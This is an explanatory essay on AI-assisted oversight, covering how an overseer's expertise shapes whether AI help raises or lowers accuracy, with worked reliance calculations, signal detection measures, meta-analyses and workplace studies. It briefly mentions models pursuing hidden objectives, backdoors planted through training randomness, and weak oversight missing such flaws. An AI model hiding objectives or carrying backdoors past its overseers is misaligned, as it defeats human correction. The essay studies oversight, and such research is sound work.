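# Why the value and risk of AI assistance depend on the overseer's expertise

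## What AI-assisted oversight is and what counts as expertise

In AI-assisted oversight, a person judges the output of one AI system with help from another. This person, the *overseer*, judges whether the output is right, safe or good enough. An overseer may be a paid rater grading a chatbot's answers or a researcher deciding whether a new model is safe to release.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025) gives a typical case from work at Google DeepMind. A chatbot has written that strawberries are a good source of vitamin C, and a rater has to mark the sentence accurate or inaccurate. The rater also sees a fact-check from a second AI system. The fact-check splits the sentence into two claims, that strawberries contain vitamin C and that the amount is a significant share of a person's daily need. It quotes web pages and finds that both claims hold, since adults need 40 mg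 a day and 100 g of strawberries supply 58.8 mg. Its overall verdict is "accurate", with 95% confidence.

One of the quoted pages gives the vitamin C content of fresh strawberries as 5 to 50 mg per 100 g. The 58.8 mg figure falls outside that range, and the assistant's summary doesn't mention the mismatch. The verdict is probably still right, but at the bottom of the range, 100 g would supply only an eighth of the daily need. Whether a rater notices this and knows what to make of it depends on the rater's expertise. A rater who simply agrees every time without checking will be right exactly as often as the assistant is.

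### Why people judge AI outputs

Human judgements affect an AI system at several stages, beginning with training. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) described a method in which people grade a model's outputs and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their grades. The first model is then trained to produce outputs with high predicted grades. Mistakes in the grades carry over into training, so if raters approve of confident falsehoods, the model is rewarded for producing them.

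Human judgment is also the standard for evaluating finished models. *EuroExec* (2026) tests how well models handle executive decisions in European business. Human experts spent more than 4,000 hours evaluating answers to 413 questions, and the paper concludes that no automatic score can yet replace them.

Before a system is deployed, somebody has to approve it. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, describes this step as an overall safety assessment, which uses all the available evidence to estimate the probability that a new model is not pursuing a hidden objective. In the paper's sketch of the near future, AI agents run many of the experiments, while people still interpret the results. The EU's AI Act gives people a similar role. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can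 effectively oversee them and, where necessary, override or stop them (European Commission, *Article 14*).

Oversight of this sort works only if the person can tell a good output from a bad one. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), it is strained when the system acts faster than a person can review its work or when the system operates outside the reviewer's expertise.

*Scalable oversight* refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI systems whose work they could not judge unaided, though the term's meaning has shifted. In 2016, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), it meant using limited human oversight effectively during training. By 2022, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues) was using it to mean supervising systems that "potentially outperform us on most skills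 relevant to the task". Jain and colleagues prefer "amplified oversight" for this later sense, because "scalable" can also mean covering a large number of outputs.

AI would be most useful where expert human judgement is scarce or unreliable, yet confidence that the AI is reliable there has to come from human judgement. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) call this a dependency trap in *Confirmation bias*. Scalable oversight is an attempt to escape the trap by strengthening the overseer. It remains largely a research programme, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

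### The assumption that checking is easier than producing

Most of these methods assume, as Leike and colleagues wrote, that for many tasks "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior". "Easier" could mean that evaluation takes less labour or requires fewer insights. The assumption has a mathematical analogue. Given a map of towns and roads, a computer using known methods can take exponentially long to find a round trip that visits every town exactly once, but anyone can quickly check a proposed trip by following it.

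If the assumption holds, people can use AI assistants to judge increasingly capable systems. Leike and colleagues proposed training a first assistant on a task simple enough for people to judge, then using it to help people judge a second, more capable system, and so on. Their example is an AI that writes fantasy novels. Reading and grading whole novels is slow, so assistants would summarise the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop, and a person would use those reports to grade the novel.

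They also conceded that yes-or-no questions are an exception, since deciding whether "yes" is right takes much the same work as answering the question. But they argued that the assumption holds again once the overseer asks for an explanation, because an explanation is typically easier to check than to write. The strawberry rater, for example, has nothing to inspect in the bare word "accurate" but can check the quoted figures, at least if the rater can read them critically.

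Jan Leike later argued at greater length that evaluating something is often easier than producing it, in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, an essay defending OpenAI's strategy at the time. Shoppers can compare smartphones that they could never build, and sports crowds can see who is winning. The essay also gives counterexamples. Signing one's name is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine. Buyers of nutritional supplements cannot judge what is in the bottle without laboratory equipment, and low-quality products often flood the market. Computer code may also be hard to evaluate. If reviewers dare not run a program because it might be malicious, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding the hidden flaw. Leike adds that someone can plant a backdoor in a model just by controlling the random numbers used in training, and that an evaluator who does not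 know this will miss it.

That last example shows that the assumption doesn't specify who finds checking easier, and the 2018 paper's own examples differ on this. According to the paper, most educated adults could do the work of the novel-writing assistants. For an AI that writes research papers, the people who find evaluation easy are peer reviewers, who are experts. A claim that holds for peer reviewers may not hold for a rater recruited online, and the case for letting non-experts supervise strong models depends on whether AI help can close that gap.

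Even expertise does not always make the assumption hold. Bowkis and colleagues point to tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. For example, leading nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light waves travelled through a medium, despite the lack of evidence for it. Experiments and new theory eventually corrected them. Bowkis and colleagues worry that a mistaken safety assessment would not leave that much time for correction, because a developer might deploy a dangerous model before anyone found the error.

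### What an assistant can show the overseer

*AI assistance* means anything an AI gives the overseer to use in making a judgement. The simplest form is a verdict, such as "accurate", which may come with a confidence score. Jain and colleagues computed theirs by running the assistant 50 times on the same sentence, discarding runs in the wrong format, and taking the share of the remaining runs that agreed with the majority verdict. A score of 95% therefore means that the assistant gave the same verdict in 95% of those remaining runs, which helps an overseer only to the extent that consistent verdicts tend to be correct.

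An explanation gives reasons for the verdict. Evidence is the source material, such as search results and verbatim quotations, and an assistant can present it without a conclusion. The difference matters in the strawberry case because the explanation leaves out the awkward range of 5 to 50 mg that appears in the evidence.

In a critique, an AI system points out flaws in the output under review. Here it might object that vitamin C content varies tenfold between strawberries. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a human judge decides between them by assessing the arguments rather than the underlying task.

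These forms of assistance leave different amounts of work to the overseer. An overseer given only a verdict has to accept or reject it, and one with no view of their own has little to go on except a general impression of how good the assistant is. An overseer given raw evidence has to read and weigh it, which takes time and some ability to tell a relevant quotation from an irrelevant one.

### Domain expertise, AI familiarity and skill at checking

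"Expert" can describe several kinds of people. *Domain expertise* is knowledge and practised skill in the subject of the output. A dietitian has it for the strawberry sentence, and would probably ask about the variety and freshness of the fruit before accepting any single figure. *AI familiarity* is experience with AI tools and their failings. A software engineer who uses chatbots all day may know that a fluent summary can misrepresent its sources, without knowing how much vitamin C counts as a lot.

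Skill at checking is another kind of expertise, and it comes from practice at judging. For their reference answers, Jain and colleagues used raters trained specifically in fact-verification. Such people need not be dietitians, but they know how to break a sentence into separate claims, look for contradicting sources, and check whether a quotation supports the claim beside it. For the main studies, the researchers recruited participants from an online platform and screened them for general competence, not for this skill.

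Rules and research often do not separate these kinds of expertise. Article 14 of the AI Act calls for overseers to understand a system's capacities and limitations and to stay aware that they may rely on it too much, which is mostly familiarity with AI. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, organisations that use high-risk systems must choose overseers with the "necessary competence, training and authority", but that wording does not specify whether the competence is in the subject, the software or checking. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of how people use AI advice and classed the participants in 20 of them as novices. It put the other two under a single heading, "Domain/AI Users". Findings from this literature are therefore mainly about novices, and applying them to specialists requires further argument.

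Expertise also depends on the question and on the model. Bowman and colleagues defined a non-expert for *sandwiching*, an experiment in which non-experts supervise a more knowledgeable model and experts then grade the result. Their non-expert understands the task but lacks some skill or knowledge needed to do it reliably, or to oversee a model doing it, without assistance. This definition does not depend on job title. A cardiologist is a non-expert on tax law, and may now know less than the model under review on some questions about the heart. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), AI has passed documented expert baselines on a broad range of bounded, well-specified tasks, while people keep an advantage in areas such as long projects and genuinely new problems.

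*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) models oversight as a contest in which the overseer and the model each have an Elo score, like chess players, and the gap between the scores predicts who will win. A player's score on a given oversight task rises with general intelligence, but only between two plateaus. On the lower plateau the player is incompetent at the task, and on the upper one extra intelligence makes no difference. In this framework, the gap matters more than the overseer's absolute level. The framework was built for AI overseers and suits them better than human ones, because a single number for general intelligence doesn't capture differences in expertise between fields, such as a brilliant cardiologist knowing no tax law. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) addresses cases where a system surpasses human abilities across many fields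 and no single expert can verify all of its work. The paper looks for ways to combine partial judgements from experts in different fields.

### Relying too much and too little

*Over-reliance* is accepting wrong AI advice when one would otherwise have judged correctly. *Under-reliance* is rejecting or ignoring AI advice that is right. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) gives the example of a doctor who dismisses an accurate AI diagnosis. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated system and overlook evidence against it.

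Automation bias is one of the causes of over-reliance. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) treats over-reliance as a behavior, regardless of how people feel about the system. For example, an overseer with forty sentences left to grade may click "agree" even though they distrust the assistant.

Researchers count over-reliance differently. The older practice, as Raees and Papangelis describe it, counts every case in which a person ends up following wrong advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) follows a stricter practice, which records the person's judgement before the advice appears and counts only those who started out right and then switched. The two counts differ most for people who know little about the subject. Suppose a novice would have marked a false sentence "accurate" anyway, and then sees an assistant do the same. The older practice counts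 this as over-reliance, but the stricter one does not, because the novice was already wrong before seeing the advice.

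## How to calculate when AI help raises or lowers accuracy

An overseer with AI help has two accuracies, one on the items the AI gets right and one on the items it gets wrong. Overall accuracy is their average, weighted by how often the AI is right. If the AI is right with probability *p*, then

assisted accuracy = *p* × (accuracy where the AI is right) + (1 − *p*) × (accuracy where the AI is wrong)

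AI help usually changes accuracy in opposite directions on the items the AI gets right and the items it gets wrong. Someone who starts agreeing with the AI more often will do better on the first kind and worse on the second, and the mix of items determines whether overall accuracy goes up or down.

In an invented example, a novice and an expert judge whether claims are true or false, and an AI that is right 90% of the time judges the same claims. Working alone, the novice is right 60% of the time and the expert 85%. For simplicity, these figures are the same for claims the AI gets right and claims it gets wrong. When the novice sees the AI's verdicts, their accuracy rises to 92% on claims the AI gets right and falls to 15% on claims it gets wrong, which comes to 0.9 × 92% + 0.1 × 15% = 84.3% overall. The expert's accuracy rises to 95% on the first group and falls to 75% on the second, which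 comes to 93% overall.

| | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted accuracy | 60% | 85% |
| With help, where the AI is right | 92% | 95% |
| With help, where the AI is wrong | 15% | 75% |
| Overall, if the AI is right 90% of the time | 84.3% | 93% |
| Overall, if the AI is right 50% of the time | 53.5% | 85% |

In the last row, the AI is right only half the time and everything else stays the same. The novice would do better without its help, and the expert gains no accuracy from it.

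### The break-even point

Let *p* be the share of items the AI gets right, *G* the gain in accuracy on those items, and *L* the loss on items it gets wrong. Help changes overall accuracy by *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*, so it raises accuracy only if *p* is greater than *L*/(*G* + *L*). The novice gains 32 points when the AI is right and loses 45 when it is wrong, so the AI must be right more than 58% of the time to help. The expert gains 10 and loses 10, so the threshold is 50%.

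Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) model these gains and losses in *Beyond AI advice*. In their model, a person answers a yes-or-no question, sees the AI's answer, and reconsiders only if the two differ. When the AI is right, the person can gain only on questions they initially got wrong, so *G* is their initial error rate times the rate at which they switch to correct advice. When the AI is wrong, they can lose only on questions they initially got right, so *L* is their initial accuracy times the rate at which they switch to wrong advice. People who know more start out more accurate, so they can gain less from the advice and lose more.

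The paper estimates both switching rates from ten datasets, on tasks such as finding lesions during colonoscopies and spotting deepfakes. When the AI contradicted people, they switched to its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. If the novice and the expert in the example both switched at these rates, the AI would have to be right more than 47% of the time to raise the novice's accuracy and more than 77% of the time to raise the expert's. An AI that is right 70% of the time would therefore raise the novice's accuracy by about 6 percentage points and lower the expert's by about 1.5.

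Experts can avoid this by being choosier about which advice they follow, as the expert in the table is. But Berger and colleagues found no systematic difference between strong and weak performers in how well they told good advice from bad or how readily they took it. Strong performers still did better on average with advice than without it, so a loss for the expert is possible but not typical.

Older research on automated aids also looked for a break-even point. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites work by Wickens and Dixon that puts it at 70 to 75% reliability. Below that, people may do worse with the aid than without it. If performance is measured by accuracy alone, a 75% threshold would mean that a piece of wrong advice lowers accuracy three times as much, on average, as a piece of right advice raises it.

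### When gains and losses change with the AI

*G* and *L* often change with *p*, although the last row of the table assumed they stay fixed. According to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people depend more on automation as it becomes more reliable, though by less than the improvement warrants. Greater dependence should raise both *G* and *L*, but the evidence on *L* is mixed. Participants in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* accepted more correct advice from a reliable aid than from an unreliable one, and were no worse at rejecting its wrong advice. Earlier studies had found that people were worse at rejecting wrong advice from the more reliable aid.

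The assumption is safer when people fail to notice that the AI has changed. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, 48 participants made diagnoses with an AI whose reliability declined over the session. Afterwards, only 6 reported the decline unprompted, and 18 did when asked directly about changes, although average trust in the system had slipped.

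Rare errors are also easier to miss. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses experiments in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. As cancerous cells became rarer, the students missed a larger share of them and raised fewer false alarms. When one cell in ten was cancerous, they missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells. Taking the majority vote of seven students raised that share, because the average student was wrong more often than right on those cells. The students were not checking an AI, but someone who checks a 90%-accurate AI also faces one wrong answer in ten.

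The cases an AI gets wrong may also be hard for people. Berger and colleagues took cases where a person and the AI disagreed, and compared both answers with that of a second person who had not seen the AI's. The second person gave the same answer as the AI 71% of the time when the AI was right, but gave a different answer only 47% of the time when it was wrong. So the example is probably generous in assuming that the novice is 60% accurate on both kinds of claim.

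### The deference baseline

Accepting every answer the AI gives requires no knowledge and yields an accuracy of *p*, the *deference baseline*. With the 90% AI, the novice improves by 24.3 points but still falls below the baseline. The expert reaches 93%, which is higher than both the baseline and the 85% the expert scores alone. This is called *complementarity*, when a human and an AI together do better than either alone.

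Over 100 claims, the novice overrules the AI about 9 times, and the AI was right in about 7 of those cases. The expert overrules it 12 times, and the AI was wrong in 7 or 8 of those. They overrule it at fairly similar rates, but the expert is more often right to do so.

*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) explains that how often a person follows the AI determines only a range for their accuracy. On yes-or-no questions, a person who overrules a 90%-accurate AI on 5 items in 100 can score anywhere from 85%, if the AI was right on all five, to 95%, if it was wrong on all five. The range narrows as they overrule it less, and a person who never overrules it scores exactly 90%. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore distinguishes between the loss caused by following the AI too much or too little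 and the loss caused by failing to recognize when to follow it.

A better AI is harder to improve on because an overseer has to correct more errors than they introduce to beat deference, and a better AI leaves fewer errors to correct. At the rates in the table, the expert stops beating deference once the AI is right more than about 94% of the time. Recchia and colleagues argue that researchers should test whether oversight protocols outperform simple deference to the model, which is harder than outperforming unassisted people.

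People may also have little to add. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) collected separate answers from people and from GPT-5-mini to questions on general knowledge, long documents and deception, among other things. The AI was wrong and the people right on only 8.9% of items, so even a perfect method of choosing between the two answers could improve on the AI's accuracy by at most 8.9 percentage points. Choosing by confidence raised accuracy from the AI's 68.9% to just 69.3%.

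Accuracy counts every mistake equally, which may not suit oversight. Per 100 claims, the novice corrects 1.5 errors and wrongly rejects 7.2 correct answers. If a missed error does more than about five times as much harm as a wrongly rejected answer, the novice's review is still better than accepting every answer automatically, not counting the novice's time.

### Catch rate and false alarm rate

Two other measures describe how well an overseer checks AI outputs. The *catch rate* is the share of wrong outputs the overseer identifies as wrong, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of correct outputs the overseer rejects. In the example, the novice catches 15% of errors with a false alarm rate of 8%, and the expert catches 75% with a false alarm rate of 5%. These figures can be read directly from the table because the questions have only two answers. On questions with more possible answers,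 an overseer can see that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose analysing such rates with signal detection theory. Suppose each output seems more or less suspicious to the overseer, who rejects everything above a cut-off, called the *criterion*. *Sensitivity* is how much more suspicious wrong outputs seem than right ones. Lowering the cut-off catches more errors but also produces more false alarms. The overseer needs greater sensitivity to catch more errors without raising more false alarms.

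If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for both kinds of output, the formulas are

sensitivity *d′* = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

criterion *c* = −½ [*z*(catch rate) + *z*(false alarm rate)]

where *z* converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A *d′* of 0 means that the overseer cannot tell wrong outputs from right ones, and a positive *c* means reluctance to reject.

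Without help, the novice's own answers would have contradicted 60% of the AI's errors and 40% of its correct answers, which gives a *d′* of 0.51 and a *c* of 0. With help, *d′* falls to 0.37 and *c* rises to 1.22. The novice becomes much more accurate, but only because they object to the AI's answers less often, and they get slightly worse at telling its errors from its correct answers. The expert's *d′* rises from 2.07 to 2.32, so the expert gets somewhat better at telling them apart.

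Experiments show similar patterns. Xu and colleagues showed people the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, on the questions where the AI was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's own 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. Weighting those gains by how often the AI was right and wrong gives 6.6 and 3.3 points, so two-thirds of the improvement came from questions the AI had answered correctly. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), explanations raised accuracy where the AI was right and lowered it where the AI was wrong, so overall accuracy barely improved.

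Overall accuracy can rise while the catch rate falls. Berger and colleagues tested a procedure in which a person and the AI answer separately and a second person settles any disagreement. In all ten datasets, this procedure was more accurate than giving people AI advice, by 4.45 percentage points overall. But on cases the AI got wrong, the procedure was right about 12 percentage points less often than people given AI advice.

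Knowledge seems to affect sensitivity more than the criterion. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some received recommendations from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw recommendations needed less evidence to say that a theme was present. Participants who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their criterion did not differ, and Benk and Miller conclude that expertise does not protect against the shift. The result is only suggestive about specialists, because the participants were laypeople and the study measured the criterion for accepting a theme, not for rejecting the AI's answer.

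### Average results across experiments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. To compare different tasks, it expressed every difference as Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. Across 370 effect sizes, people with AI beat people alone by an average of 0.64, but fell short of the better of the two alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The average team was therefore in the novice's position, helped by the AI but less accurate than the better of the two alone.

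Combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.46 when people were the stronger party, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was stronger. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI. They illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, in which the AI was 73% accurate on two tasks. People scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI at spotting fake hotel reviews, and 81% alone and 90% with the AI at classifying bird images.

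Both groups came from the same participant pool, so "stronger" describes how people compare with the AI on a task, not their training. The meta-analysis compared types of participant directly and found no significant difference. Results also varied widely between experiments, and Recchia and colleagues point out that the 2022 and 2023 studies, taken alone, show no overall effect.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) is a follow-up on generative AI in which AI agents searched the literature, read the papers and extracted the numbers. By October 2026 they had collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, nearly all of them absent from the earlier analysis. People with AI outperformed people alone by an effect size of 0.53. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.35, or by 0.20 without the outlying experiments.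 People again gained more from AI when it was better than they were at the task. Crowdworkers gained less than other participants, but they may also have done different tasks with different systems.

These averages may partly reflect how researchers run their experiments. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the correct answers as they went along. When the AI explained its answers but participants got no such feedback, human–AI combinations scored 0.31 below the better of the human or AI alone. With both explanations and feedback, they scored 0.30 above it, although the uncertainty range included zero. No study had varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between the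 studies could explain the contrast. Feedback would also be hard to supply where scalable oversight is most needed, because nobody can readily tell the overseer which answers were right.

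## Why help that serves beginners can hold back experts

Experts gain less from advice than beginners partly because they have fewer mistakes to correct. Research on teaching suggests another reason, which applies even when the help contains no errors. Instruction that helps beginners learn can hinder people who already know the material. Psychologists call this the *expertise reversal effect* and usually explain it with *cognitive load theory*, according to which how well people learn depends on the demands a task places on memory.

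### How correct guidance becomes a burden

Kalyuga (2007), in *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction*, starts from the limits of working memory, which holds what people are consciously thinking about. It can hold only a little new information, and only briefly. Long-term memory has practically unlimited room and stores knowledge in organised structures called *schemas*. A schema combines many details into something working memory can treat as one item. An electrician, for example, may see one familiar circuit in a wiring diagram that a beginner sees as dozens of separate symbols.

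People also use schemas to decide what to do next. Those without them fall back on trial and error, which can take up so much working memory that they learn little from the exercise. Guidance can stand in for the missing schemas by showing beginners what to look at and what to do.

An expert already has that guidance in memory. When a textbook or an assistant supplies it again, the expert has to read it, match it to what they know and reconcile any differences, which uses working memory that the task needs. In the AI fact-check on strawberries and vitamin C, a rater who knows nothing about nutrition needs the line saying that adults require 40 mg a day. A dietitian already has a figure in mind. If it is the higher American recommendation, the dietitian has to work out why the two differ before returning to the claim about strawberries.

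Kalyuga, Chandler and Sweller demonstrated the reversal in 1998 with trainees learning to read electrical wiring diagrams. Some studied diagrams with explanatory text embedded in them, and others studied the diagrams alone. All received the same intensive training, and the researchers repeated the comparison as the trainees' skill grew. The trainees with the text at first scored 1.89 standard deviations higher on a fault-finding test, but by the end they scored 0.88 lower. On a second test, about operating and troubleshooting the circuits, their lead of 1.67 became a deficit of 0.44. By then trainees also rated the bare diagrams as easier to study. This fits the theory, although difficulty ratings measure working memory load only indirectly.

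These "experts" had trained for only a matter of weeks. Kalyuga uses the word narrowly to mean fluency at one class of tasks, so even preschool children can be experts at folding paper. The effect therefore depends on how much someone knows about the task, whatever their profession.

Help that experts don't need may hold them back if the layout makes it hard to ignore. In another study that Kalyuga reviews, Yeung and colleagues gave readers a text with definitions of difficult words, printed either above the words or in a glossary at the end. Fifth-graders understood more with the definitions above the words, while university students understood more with the glossary, which they could ignore.

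Knowledge does not always make guidance redundant. Lee and colleagues taught middle-school students how gases behave, using a simulation that showed temperature, pressure and volume either as words and numbers or with added pictures, such as a burner for temperature. When the lesson dealt with two of these quantities at once, the pictures helped students who knew little science and hindered those who knew more, but when it dealt with all three, the pictures helped both groups. An expert may still need guidance on a problem beyond their knowledge, and people who oversee very capable models would often face such problems.

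Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod pooled this research in a 2025 meta-analysis of 60 studies, with 176 effect sizes and almost 6,000 participants. According to Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, a summary written for teachers, learners with little prior knowledge did better with high support than with low support, by 0.505 standard deviations, while learners with a lot of prior knowledge did worse, by 0.428. If scores follow a bell curve, high support would put the average beginner at about the 69th percentile of beginners with low support, and the average knowledgeable learner at about the 33rd percentile of knowledgeable learners with low support. The effect was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities. The two averages don't show how much prior knowledge learners have when high support starts to hurt them.

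### Learning from instruction and judging advice

All these studies measure how much people learn from accurate instruction. But the advice an overseer receives may be wrong, and what matters is the judgement they make while they have it. Applying the expertise reversal effect to oversight is therefore an analogy that needs its own evidence.

The analogy is weakest for beginners. Beginners in the wiring experiment benefited from trusting the text because it was right, but a beginner who trusts wrong advice from an AI will get the wrong answer. The analogy is stronger for experts, who have to reconcile advice with their own knowledge whether or not the advice is right, and wrong advice may take longer to reconcile.

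Some reversals appear in performance as well as in learning. *Educational Implications of Expertise Reversal Effects in Learning and Performance* (Kalyuga, Rikers and Paas, 2012) describes medical research in which less experienced students sometimes recalled specific cases better than seasoned practitioners. In sport, novices performed well when they concentrated on technique and accuracy, but the same conditions held back experts, who did better when they had to be fast. Neither finding is about people weighing advice.

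In *Tool and Tutor?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment on beginners and a fallible AI. They gave 336 second-year medical students a lecture and a 25-minute workshop on diagnosing lung cancer, then asked them to judge 30 chest scans, half of which showed cancer. In some workshops, the lecturer talked students through an AI's annotations of ten real cases. In the others, students learned without AI. Half of each group then had the AI's annotations during the test. Students who had AI at both stages were the most accurate.

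Among students who saw the AI's advice during the test, those who had also trained with it had a lower false alarm rate (they disagreed with 15.5% of its correct diagnoses, against 22.8% for the others) but almost the same catch rate (they disagreed with 65.5% of its wrong diagnoses, against 66.7%). He and colleagues take this as a sign that the training taught students something about diagnosis, because mere familiarity with the AI should have made them accept more of its wrong advice too. That seems a fair reading, but a lecturer had guided these students through every annotation, and beginners who learn from an AI on their own have nobody to point out its mistakes.

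### Where the least skilled gain most

Studies of people at work offer a broader test, although most measure what people produce with AI, not how well they check its output. The best-known result, from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2024), favours beginners. The study covered 5,172 customer support agents for a company that sells business software. An assistant built on GPT-3 followed each customer chat and suggested replies, which agents could use, edit or ignore. The company introduced it to agents at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those who did not yet.

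Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour. Among less skilled and less experienced agents, the gain was 30%. Agents with two months' experience did as well with AI as agents with more than six months' experience did without it. The assistant made the most skilled agents slightly faster but slightly lowered the quality of their conversations. Even so, they followed its suggestions more over time.

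This pattern could arise because skilled agents had little room to improve, or because the suggestions interfered with knowledge they already had. Only the second would be a reversal in Kalyuga's sense. Lack of room can explain a small gain but not a fall in quality, so something was hindering the best agents. They may have spent effort reconciling two possible replies, or they may equally have accepted replies worse than their own, which takes no effort. The study did not measure mental load, so it can't distinguish between these last two explanations.

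Much of the weaker agents' benefit came from copying the AI's good suggestions. Those who followed the suggestions more closely gained more, and their messages came to resemble those of skilled agents. They also seem to have learned from the suggestions. During software outages, agents still did better than they had before the AI arrived, especially those who had followed it closely. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, also found that agents with AI replied faster.

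In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that AI helped weaker performers most, even among highly qualified people. They studied 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, which hires around 1% of applicants. About half the consultants worked through 18 tasks on developing and marketing a new shoe, of a kind GPT-4 had handled well in advance tests. On average, graders scored the work of consultants without AI at 4.4 out of 10. Consultants with GPT-4 averaged 5.7, or 5.9 if they had also received a short introduction to writing prompts. AI users completed about 12% more of the tasks and worked about 25% faster. Consultants who scored in the lower half on an earlier practice task gained more than those in the upper half, though both groups improved.

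### When users have to choose what to follow

The other consultants in that experiment worked on a problem that the researchers had designed to be beyond GPT-4's competence. They had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The interview notes contained details that changed the answer, though the accompanying spreadsheet seemed to hold all the necessary data. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants made the right recommendation. With GPT-4, 70.6% did, and with GPT-4 and the introduction to prompting, only 60% did. The difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance, but the results show no sign that greater familiarity with the AI helped consultants avoid the mistake, although it had improved their work on the shoe tasks.

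The consultants' wrong answers also became harder to recognise. Graders who did not know the right recommendation rated each answer for clarity and persuasiveness, and they gave wrong answers higher marks when these were written with AI. A manager who relied on the quality of the argument would have been less likely to notice the mistake.

In customer support, AI was most useful to the people who had been doing worst, but a trial in Kenya found the opposite. The researchers recruited 640 owners of small businesses, such as fast-food joints, poultry farms and internet cafés (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024, *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*). A random half could ask a GPT-4 business adviser any question over WhatsApp. The other half received standard business guides, which hardly anyone seems to have used. The researchers then tracked revenues and profits.

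On average, the adviser made no detectable difference. But owners whose businesses had been performing above the median did about 15% better with it, and those below the median did about 8% worse. The evidence for the loss is stronger, because the uncertainty range for the high performers' gain includes zero. The later journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports a loss of nearly 10%.

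Otis and colleagues looked for the cause in 4,810 messages to the adviser and in the owners' own accounts of what they had changed. Strong and weak performers asked similar questions, and a statistical model could not distinguish the two groups better than chance from either their questions or the answers they received. The average owner received about 24 suggestions, and the groups differed in which ones they acted on. Weak performers with the adviser were more likely than those without it to mention discounts or advertising, which may not bring in enough new customers to cover their cost. Strong performers found changes that suited their business, such as renting out gaming accessories in an internet café or finding another source of power during blackouts.

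This part of the analysis was exploratory, and business performance is only a rough measure of expertise. A profitable owner may have had better judgement, but may also have had more cash to carry out a good idea. Experience with AI does not seem to explain the result, because owners who had used ChatGPT before the trial benefited no more than those who had not.

Harvard Business Review's *Gen AI Won't Make Your Employees Experts* (2026) describes an experiment at IG Group, a British fintech firm, that compared people with different levels of relevant expertise. Each of 78 employees had to come up with an idea for an article for the company's website and then write it. Some were the company's regular writers, others were marketing specialists who knew roughly what the writers did, and the rest were software developers and data scientists. The researchers assigned AI help at random, and executives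 scored the results from 1 to 5.

AI closed the gap between the groups in ideas. Without it, the writers averaged 3.82, and the marketers and technologists just over 3. With it, all three groups scored between 4.05 and 4.18. In writing, marketers with AI scored 3.92, almost the same as the writers' 3.96 with AI, but the technologists scored 3.38 with AI and 3.42 without it. Small differences mean little with 78 people split six ways, but the technologists' full-point gain in ideas is much larger than the change in their writing scores.

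Many technologists pasted in the AI's text because they could not tell which parts to keep. If most did so, their score of 3.38 is roughly what the AI's writing would score by itself, which makes it a deference baseline for the task. The writers and marketers beat it by more than half a point. So people who knew what a good article looked like could improve on the AI's text, while the technologists only matched it. The marketers' result suggests that an overseer who knows the field well enough to recognise good work may not need to be able to do it unaided.

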